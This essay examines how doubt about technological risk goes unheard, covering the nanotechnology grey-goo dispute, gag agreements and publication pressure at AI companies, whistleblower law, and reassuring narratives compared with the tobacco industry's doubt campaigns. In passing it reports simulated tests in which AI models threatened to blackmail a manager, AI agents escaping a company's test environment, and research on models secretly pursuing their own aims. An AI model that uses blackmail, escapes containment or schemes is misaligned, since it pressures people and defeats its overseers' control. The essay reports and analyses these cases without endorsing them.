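A 2014 Lux study, partly funded by the NSF, estimated that products containing nanotechnology had brought in just over $1 trillion in 2013. By that measure the forecast came true early, but the measure can include the full price of a $30,000 car because it has a nanoparticle coating. BCC Research, another market research firm, used a much narrower definition and put the market at about $26 billion in 2014, roughly one-fortieth of Lux's figure.

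Semiconductors show why a forecast like this could hardly fail. Chipmakers were already shrinking their components, and when these passed below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, ordinary chips became nanotechnology under the official definition. Worldwide chip sales were about $335 billion in 2015, more than the forecast required, but they would probably have been similar if nobody had ever used the word "nanotechnology".

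### From grey goo to toxic particles

As scientists rejected grey goo, they directed attention to a more plausible danger from very small particles, which can be more reactive than larger pieces of the same material and can reach parts of the body that larger ones can't. In April 2003 Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified to Congress about long-term risks, while Colvin spoke about the effects of fullerenes and nanotubes on health and the environment. Granqvist and Laurila found that no futurists took part in a major NNI workshop on social implications that December.

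Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering likewise set aside self-replicating machines in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, their July 2004 report for the government. They found no evidence that such machines were a realistic prospect and concentrated on free nanoparticles and nanotubes. They recommended that regulators treat these as new substances, even when the same chemical was already used in larger pieces, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

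Research has since justified some of this concern. In 2008, British scientists reported that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in the abdomens of mice. But even plausible fears need checking. A widely reported 2004 experiment found signs of brain damage in fish exposed to fullerenes, and later work suggested that a solvent used to prepare the particles could cause such effects.

The turn to toxicity also served the interests of researchers and companies. *Toxicology as a nanoscience?* notes that the spread of national programmes gave many disciplines an opportunity to adapt their research to nanotechnology. Toxicity was also a familiar kind of problem for chemists and companies, who could manage it with tests and exposure limits.

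Drexler moved away from grey goo in the same period. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that roam and copy themselves. They argued that fixed machines inside a factory would be simpler and more efficient, and that nobody was likely to build a runaway replicator by accident. They were more concerned about deliberate misuse, such as new weapons.

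Drexler had an interest in saying so, because Granqvist and Laurila report that he and Peterson wanted to play down self-replication so that others would take Foresight seriously. But the technical argument predated this pressure, since *Nanosystems* had described such factories in 1992. An assembler could therefore be possible even if grey goo was not a serious danger, which Smalley's argument had not allowed for.

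### Whether to spend attention on speculative dangers

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more general case against discussing futures like Drexler's. According to *From Nano to Quantum*, he argued that people have limited resources for ethical thinking and that speculation diverts those resources from duller but equally important developments. He criticised reasoning that starts with an "if", such as "if assemblers could extend life indefinitely", and then moves to what society must do about the result, as though the "if" were settled. Nordmann and Rip later recommended a "reality check" on promises before any ethical debate about them.

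One reply is that early assessment has little except speculation to examine, because an emerging technology exists mainly as visions, promises and expectations (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011). If ethicists wait until a product exists, companies and governments may already have made the decisions that matter. Nordmann's argument also depends on how much attention a question would take and how bad the outcome could be. An expert study of whether assemblers could work would have used a tiny part of the programme's $3.7 billion budget.

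Nordmann and Rip's reality check partly answers this objection, because it means examining a speculative claim before building on it. The House's version of the molecular manufacturing study would have been a good example. The people who considered Drexler's vision a distraction removed that version, which made it harder to show that they were right.

### What the exclusion cost and gained

The exclusion probably made it easier to protect research budgets, and it gave toxicologists a clearer subject. It also prolonged the dispute over assemblers. *A Matter of Size* appeared more than two years after the act and covered assemblers only because its committee interpreted its instructions broadly.

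The exclusion did little to improve public understanding, because scientists and officials kept promising a revolution. Robert Sparrow points out in *Revolutionary and familiar, inevitable and precarious* that advocates described nanotechnology as both revolutionary and familiar. A field's advocates can use the first description to ask for money and the second to answer worries about safety.

Scientists and officials repeated a trillion-dollar forecast that hardly anyone had tested, while the industry group lobbied against a test of the assembler. This difference in standards is the best evidence that interests affected the outcome, but it does not make Drexler right. Chemists had doubted the assembler before they had nanotechnology budgets to defend, and Smalley's question about which reactions would work still has no adequate answer. To dismiss the risk of extinction from AI by comparing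 it with grey goo, someone would need a technical objection as specific as Smalley's.

Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. This is only moderate evidence for Smalley's view, because few people have had the money to try.

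## How doubt goes unheard in AI companies and communities

Drexler and Smalley argued publicly about molecular assemblers in a magazine, but a researcher who doubts an AI company's plans may tell only a few colleagues, or nobody. Outsiders then see agreement and cannot tell how much of it is real.

Doubt can disappear in at least four ways, which leave different traces:

| How doubt disappears | What happens inside | What an outsider would observe |
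|---|---|---|
| Legal and financial penalties | Speaking would break a contract or cost someone shares or a job | People leave without giving reasons, and those who do speak have often given up money |
| Selection | Doubters never join, or they leave | Those who remain agree sincerely, even in private, and the doubters work elsewhere |
| Self-censorship | People expect disapproval or a worse career, so they keep quiet | Anonymous statements are more critical than signed ones |
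| Control over publication | Reviewers block or soften a result, or researchers avoid the topic | Published results lean one way, and former staff describe papers that never appeared |

Cancelling a contract frees people to speak only if the contract was keeping them quiet, so it has no effect on doubters who never applied for the job.

### How one cautious person can keep 99 silent

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran examined *preference falsification*, which means publicly stating a view one does not hold because of social or material pressure. For example, an employee might praise a launch plan in a meeting while privately thinking it reckless. Each such statement adds to the pressure on the next speaker, who sees one more colleague apparently in favour.

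*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, presents a simple model of how such situations last or end. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose that 100 employees all have doubts about their company and that their thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone else. The person with threshold 1 then speaks, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

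If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but nobody would be willing to be second, so the other 99 would stay silent. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, and nobody's opinion of the company would change, but an outsider would see one eccentric instead of a revolt.

Public unanimity can therefore depend on something as small as one person's caution or one clause in a contract, and it can end suddenly. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until they fell within months of one another in 1989.

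The model assumes that everybody can see who has spoken, and the example assumes that all 100 people have doubts. If 99 of them sincerely agreed with their managers, an outsider would still see only one person speak. Silence is therefore consistent with widespread doubt but doesn't prove it, and how to weigh it as evidence is a separate problem.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Until someone was willing to take that risk, the public heard little criticism from departing employees.

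Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and carried his signature. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the promise unless it was mutual. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company was removing those terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

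In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement agreements by then, so those agreements can't have been their only worry. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

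*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, an article in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), summarised New York magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It reported that companies may require departing employees to promise not to disparage them in order to keep shares they have already earned. The eight left in different years, so some may have been describing terms their companies have since withdrawn.

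### Research a company would rather not publish

An employee who is free to criticise the company may still be unable to publish the data that would support the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee calling the company's review process an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. Another former researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

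Both former employees spoke anonymously, and either could have a grievance. But their account could be tested if OpenAI let an outside auditor compare how long reviewers spent on favourable and unfavourable papers, and what changes they asked for.

Wired reported a similar dispute in December 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, OpenAI economist Tom Cunningham said the economic research team was under pressure to act as the company's advocate. OpenAI disputed this and said it had expanded the research.

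The best-known earlier case was at Google. In 2020, the company told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the harms of large language models or remove its employees' names from it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru said Google fired her over the dispute, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. The paper passed peer review at a conference the following year, which counts against Google's explanation but doesn't disprove it, because reviewers sometimes accept flawed papers.

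A result is unwelcome to a company when it conflicts with what the company wants people to expect. Anthropic has published simulated tests in which its models threatened to blackmail a manager. Most companies would hide such a result, but it fits Anthropic's message that AI is dangerous and needs careful developers. Publishing a result that made its own safety methods look useless, or the danger look small, would be better evidence of its openness.

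### Coxon, Robinson and the people who answered them

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026, resigned in September and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake.

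Coxon gave up his equity to leave, as Mills reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that he spoke for money, especially with Anthropic about to sell shares to the public. It does not show that Anthropic was punishing him, because technology companies usually hand over shares in stages, and someone who leaves after four months can lose most of them even if the company never demands silence.

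Two Anthropic employees who kept their jobs then publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees in more senior positions were more concerned.

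These replies are strong evidence that Anthropic's staff can say AI is dangerous, but weaker evidence that they can express other doubts. Amodei says AI is dangerous too, and he called for a slowdown a few days later. An employee would probably find it harder to say that Anthropic's "calculated bet" on building the technology is a mistake, as Coxon did when he left, or that the danger is exaggerated.

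Joe Benton's behaviour fits the threshold model closely. He had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join the evaluator METR, and had planned to explain his decision later. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. More people were speaking that week, though his opinion of the companies had not changed. A petition has the same effect on a larger scale, since the thousandth employee to sign the one on pacing AI automation took a much smaller risk than the first.

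David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI was more specific. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years there, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company moved from launch to launch too fast to be careful, and that AI needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. He wrote that OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety and security measures. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson's objection that the improvements come after failures.

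Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no known link to Robinson's departure. Outsiders can't easily judge such a case, because companies have real secrets to protect and a dismissal for leaking looks the same whether the leak endangered security or only embarrassed somebody. It would help to know whether the company is as strict with employees who leak good news.

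Internal dissent sometimes works. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to describe a dispute that Greg Brockman lost to his own staff. The public learned about it only because somebody passed on the messages, so there may be other successes unknown to outsiders. The former employees featured in New York magazine fared worse. According to 不懂经, they found that leaders listened carefully, promised changes and then did not make them.

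### Whether doubters should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked researchers who put safety first to quit frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that researchers inside these companies have more information and resources. He has a stake in the advice, since he ended by recruiting for organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

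The threshold model leaves out people who talk themselves out of their doubts. Bengio says that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his work was harmless. An anonymous survey would not have found his doubt, because he had dismissed it himself rather than hidden it from others.

The usual objection to leaving is that someone less worried will take the job. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) argues that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind and will not care about extinction. He recommends joining, announcing in advance what would make one resign, and coordinating with colleagues.

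If he is right about the replacements, departures also distort what outsiders see. Suppose 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees have serious doubts. If 100 of them leave and enthusiasts replace them, the share of doubters falls from 20 to 10 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A journalist who surveyed the staff before and after might report that confidence was growing.

Departures can also remove the people who speak first. If the employee with threshold 0 leaves Granovetter's group silently, none of the remaining employees will speak first. But if that person voices doubt publicly when resigning, and former colleagues count the statement toward their own thresholds, the chain can continue, as it did when Hubinger and Marks answered Coxon. A public resignation may therefore increase open doubt for a few weeks but reduce it inside the company for years, though nobody has measured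 which effect is larger.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. The signers of the 2024 letter objected that many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

California partly filled that gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports and give the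 person who made the report monthly updates on their response.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. That probably included Robinson but not Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. The protection also does not cover reports to the press or the public, so neither man could have relied on it for what he published. Older California law gives broader protection to employees who report illegal conduct. Anthropic's staff gained further protection when the company sold shares in November, because the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders.

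The European Union's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. Those rules can also protect someone who goes to the press about an imminent danger to the public.

The main US federal proposal on this subject is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws, violations or dangers to public safety, and stop companies from using employment contracts to take that protection away. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

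Laws like these address the first of the four ways that doubt disappears. They may encourage a few people with low thresholds to speak, which could lead others to do the same, but they can't make a company publish a paper or hire a sceptic.

### Doubt among people who worry about AI

People who warn about AI also have employers, friends and funders who share their view. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found the field more divided than an outsider might infer. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. McLean did not cover every topic in every interview, so the remaining experts did not necessarily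 hold intermediate views.

Doubt can go unheard because nobody has asked about it. McLean asked people for their own view of the world and told them not to defer to others, which may have brought out differences that usually stay hidden. Several of them disagreed under their own names, so not all of them were afraid to speak. McLean's explanation is that many opinions had never been written down, only thought or discussed over lunch.

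The interviews have a serious gap, however, because they leave out both ends of the range of opinion. Nobody from MIRI, whose staff hold some of the bleakest views, was available. Everyone McLean approached accepted, at least in part, that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so the interviews can't show what happens to a member who decides that the danger is negligible.

When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, respondents often said it was too insular and didn't think independently enough. Transformer reports that many researchers live near one another in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, work in the same few buildings and date one another. They often publish on LessWrong instead of in journals. To join the related AI Alignment Forum, a researcher must first earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Alex Altair, who recently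 vetted applicants for a research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew. These practices select for people whom members already know and trust, even though nobody intends to exclude doubters.

Transformer also quotes a 2025 paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and read too much into the animals' signs. The paper warns that worried AI researchers could make the same mistake, since many of the studies come from a small, overlapping group of authors. The paper takes the danger seriously, so it is harder to dismiss as the work of the field's opponents.

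Other critics say that people suffer for disagreeing. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of how scholars study existential risk. Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether funders would punish them. Both thought extinction was a real risk and were criticizing the field's methods, so someone who rejected the risk altogether might expect to be treated worse. But this account comes from people who felt harmed, and it doesn't show that any funder withdrew a grant.

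People can also feel pressure not to criticise the companies. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) thinks that junior safety researchers hold back criticism because a mentor or job at a leading laboratory is so valuable to them. He has heard people worry about antagonising Anthropic even when they thought its fellowships mostly did not produce safety research. He also says that Coefficient Giving has never directly funded advocacy for a pause. A junior researcher may therefore have reasons to hide a suspicion that the companies are more reckless than colleagues say, as well as any doubt that AI is as dangerous as colleagues think.

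There is good evidence of open argument too. On 31 October the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the idea that companies should stop on their own and that worried employees should all quit. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), whose title stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", he argued that if a global pause fails, humanity will need careful companies in the lead, with good safety teams. Three well-known people published rebuttals within a month:

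- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.
- Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, said that Alexander had ignored a better version, in which a company pauses, moves its staff to safety and product work, and resumes if its rivals don't follow.
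- Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that Alexander's plan amounts to racing ahead because "we are the good guys", while calling him one of his heroes.

People who feared for their standing would be unlikely to argue like this, though all four were established writers or researchers with less to lose than a newcomer. The exchange also showed how poorly members can judge one another's opinions. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thought the community had reached a consensus for stopping unilaterally, while Mowshowitz himself did not think there was a consensus even for focusing on a global pause.

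They were arguing about what to do about the danger, not whether it exists. A prize competition is better evidence of whether doubts about the danger itself get a hearing. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered $225,000 for essays that could change its views on AI. One of the two first prizes went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to slip out of control in a sudden leap. A second prize went to David Wheaton for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. The field's largest funder was paying people to argue that a central fear was exaggerated. But the prize was a one-off, and a researcher who agreed with Wheaton would still have had to find an employer.

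## Reassuring accounts of AI and whose interests they serve

Pope and Wheaton won their prizes by arguing that one route to disaster was unlikely. Most people who play down the danger of AI make broader claims, which often differ from one another. A *reassuring narrative* is an account on which AI's dangers are small, distant or manageable by ordinary means. It can rest on the claim that catastrophe is impossible, that it is far off, that ordinary safeguards will be enough, or that slowing down would be worse.

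Few people say outright that an AI catastrophe is impossible, but Cal Newport, a Georgetown University computer scientist and author, comes close. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, which would rule out any disaster that depends on it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks humanlike AI is far off, and said in a July talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that there was "still a very long way to go".

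Andrew Sharp, a technology writer and podcaster, trusts ordinary safeguards. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), he pointed out that launching nuclear weapons takes several people and that most large financial institutions keep backups disconnected from any network. President Trump argues that slowing down would be worse, because China might win.

These people contradict one another. Sharp expects self-improving AI soon, if it doesn't already exist, while Newport thinks the companies can't build superintelligence at all. Someone could also believe that the race to build AI will probably end badly but that losing it would be worse. So someone who opposes a slowdown doesn't necessarily think AI is safe.

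| Claim | Holder | What the holder could gain | What the holder could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is impossible | Newport | Readers for his essays and books | His reputation as a guide to technology |
| It is far off | Narayanan | Readers for a planned book, support for a new research group | His standing as an analyst of AI |
| Ordinary safeguards will cope | Sharp | Subscribers who are tired of alarm | Credibility |
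| Slowing down is worse | Trump | Growth, industry support, a lead over China | Votes, if people blame him for a disaster |

### The case for AI as a normal technology

The most fully developed reassuring case comes from two people who don't sell AI, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that AI's largest effects on society will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't imply that it will matter little.

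The delay comes from the number of steps between a better model and a changed economy. Companies must turn the model into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work. Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories. Owners first tried to put electric power where the steam engine had been, which did not work well. It took about 40 years to learn that electricity could power machines wherever they stood, which let owners lay out the factory around an assembly line.

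He also separates capability from reliability. An AI agent that gets 70 percent of its tasks right might succeed at the same tasks every time, so a company could safely hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30 percent of the time, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

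He also does not think that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, would automatically lead to superintelligence. If a model designed a cancer drug in an afternoon, the drug would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

Slow adoption of AI by businesses doesn't protect against criminals, who can use it without reorganising a workplace. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026. They argued separately that restricting the best models would delay misuse by only months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind. To delay it longer, governments would have to control more and more of what people may publish. They noted that the US government restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, and that encryption later became the basis of online banking.

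They would rather spend money on *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. This includes testing the computer security of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology. They admit that this requires competent everyday government, which the United States often lacks. Their best examples come from cybersecurity, where defenders can repair a flaw and try again, but resilience is a weaker answer to harms from which nobody could recover.

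### What the capabilities of late 2026 have tested

Narayanan said in July that language models seemed "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except possibly in narrow areas of mathematics. Three months later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is central to its field. His claim now looks much weaker, but his broader distinction between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended tasks holds up better, because a computer can check a proof.

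He and his colleagues have tested the open-ended side. They gave AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that researchers had already addressed in an unreleased paper. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. But those results came before the October proof, and METR reported in November that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, and the results could prove its members wrong.

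Over the past year, the claim that people can keep control of AI has become harder to defend. Agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment, which shows that a leading company can lose control of its tools for a while. Sharp is right that the agents did very limited damage, and one escape doesn't show that people will lose control permanently.

The economic premise has held up best. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan could point to unemployment below 5 percent and ordinary economic growth. But the theory predicts change over decades and is only in its second year, so few of its predictions can be tested yet.

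Narayanan has always qualified the theory, saying it holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. In September, he wrote that he did not think an intelligence explosion was imminent, but that a fully closed loop of AI building AI could end human control. Although he is a leading proponent of the reassuring view, he wants governments to consider limiting this loop, which people alarmed about AI also fear, and he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power.

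*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay, also have a stake in its reception. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called it the most influential thing either had done and announced a book for 2027. Neither their stake nor readers' hopes change the facts that bear on the essay's argument, such as how long a clinical trial takes.

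An older argument assumed that there would be visible warning signs. After a 2023 statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that such an extinction was extremely unlikely. They argued that AI depends on people for power, chips and cables, so it would have reason to preserve humanity until machines ran every mine, ship and chip factory. Each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene.

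Three of the four authors were academics and one was a Google vice president, but their affiliations don't affect the strength of the argument about chip factories. Its weakness is that a warning sign helps only if somebody stops. The four also suggested that most AI researchers must privately think extinction very unlikely, since they kept working in the field. That inference fails because people can stay in the field while believing the risk is substantial. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts it above 10 percent and still works at Anthropic.

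### The tobacco method

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, warned in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) that companies could use sincere doubts about superintelligence for dishonest ends. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which seeks a better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has some other goal, such as avoiding regulation. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

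His model was the tobacco industry, whose method the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). It worked roughly as follows:

1. **Promise to investigate.** In December 1953, after experiments in which cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, pledging to support research.
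2. **Fund research that points elsewhere.** The companies paid respectable scientists to study other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity.
3. **Keep the question open.** They presented the remaining uncertainty as a dispute between equal sides and pressed journalists to cover both.
4. **Turn doubt into delay.** They argued that governments should not act until scientists had settled the matter.

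Some of the same scientists later cast doubt on acid rain and global warming. The tobacco campaign was deceptive because of what the companies knew. In a 1969 memo, an executive at one company wrote that "doubt is our product", and in 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the companies had defrauded the public. Baum points to a similar split at ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed climate change while the company questioned it in publicity campaigns.

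In 2018 Baum found only hints of self-interested doubt about AI risk. Some academics played down superintelligence to protect their field from another collapse in funding, and executives at Facebook and Google's parent company dismissed the danger. He thought a campaign to spread such doubt could work unusually well, because the people best placed to judge the risk would be those building the technology, and some of the companies also controlled what the public read.

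### Where the comparison holds

Baum wrote that companies would have a strong motive once general AI became profitable, and they now have that motive. Former OpenAI employees said that papers on AI's downsides faced a higher standard. The practice they described resembles the tobacco companies' selective use of research.

But the AI industry differs greatly from the tobacco industry. The heads of several AI laboratories have said something close to "our products might kill everyone", which no tobacco chief executive told the public about cigarettes. The tobacco companies were also denying evidence from patients and laboratory animals. Nobody can run a comparable experiment to test whether AI would cause human extinction, so there would be a good deal of doubt about that risk even if no company had funded any.

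Narayanan and Kapoor call for governments to reduce uncertainty, and tobacco executives also asked for more research, but the similar wording proves little. Unlike the executives, Narayanan and Kapoor run tests that could show they are wrong, and they publish the results.

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts by technology commentators, including investors, and concludes that the texts' economic assumptions favour particular political interests. This kind of analysis can show whom a claim would help, but private records would be needed to show that the person making it didn't believe it.

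No public document shows an AI company privately accepting a high risk of catastrophe while paying others to deny it. This is only weak evidence that no such document exists, because the tobacco industry's internal papers became public decades after they were written, mostly through lawsuits and leaks.

People can also defend a reassuring view for reasons unrelated to money. Baum criticised the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has written widely on human progress, suspecting that he had put a reassuring conclusion before the analysis. Baum admitted that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. Pinker still defends this view, most recently in an essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom (Pinker, 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). In October, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker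 has an interest in the success of his thesis about progress, as most scholars have in theirs, but that is very different from a paid campaign.

### Who pays for reassurance

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the plainest commercial case against slowing down when he advised running as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen had gone further in his 2023 manifesto, calling deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

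Leading the Future, the political committee that Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman support, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It says it wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules and whose founders had hoped to raise $50 million.

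On those early figures, opponents of stricter rules had nearly four times as much as Public First hoped for, but by October the balance had shifted towards the safety groups.

Campaign money works differently from the tobacco companies' research grants, because a committee can defeat a supporter of regulation with advertisements about taxes or crime, without persuading voters that AI is safe. Brockman's donations are the closest parallel to the tobacco companies' double position, since he was funding opponents of state rules while Sam Altman accepted outside oversight. But the donations don't show that either man was insincere, since someone can consider AI dangerous and still prefer federal law to 50 state laws.

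### Trump from "hoax" to guardrails

Trump's government wants economic growth and a lead over China, and both goals make slowing AI development unattractive. Some of his allies were still worried. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the Anthropic employees' warnings in September, according to Fortune (2026).

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Five days later he promised not to hinder the industry, but also to use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD". This was a different claim, because it implied that AI could do real harm. At the United Nations that month he repeated his line about winning the race, but now called AI "super intelligence" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*).

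In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Over ten weeks, Trump moved from denying the danger of AI to saying that modest safeguards would handle it, while his argument about winning the race stayed the same. His stake in growth and rivalry explains why he kept that argument, but not why he changed what he said about the danger. Voters, worried allies or evidence from his advisers could have prompted that change.

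In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, the political writer Michael Lind (2026) cited Lina Khan, a former regulator who fought the large technology companies, as support for Trump's position because she also wanted to use existing law. Agreement between people with opposed interests is better evidence than agreement among allies. But Khan wrote that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts" while enforcing the laws they have, so she did not say that existing law was enough.

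### What interest shows about each claim

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) warns sceptics against dismissing people who are worried about AI as charlatans, since many of them are well informed. Worried people should be equally slow to dismiss the sceptics. How much a speaker's interest matters depends on the claim.

Interests matter least in judging the claim that catastrophe is impossible, because that claim is about what machines can do. The laboratories profit from the belief that they can build superintelligence, so Newport has reason to distrust their forecasts, but his distrust doesn't prove that what they forecast cannot happen. To prove that, he would need a technical argument about what limits AI that also accounts for the October proof.

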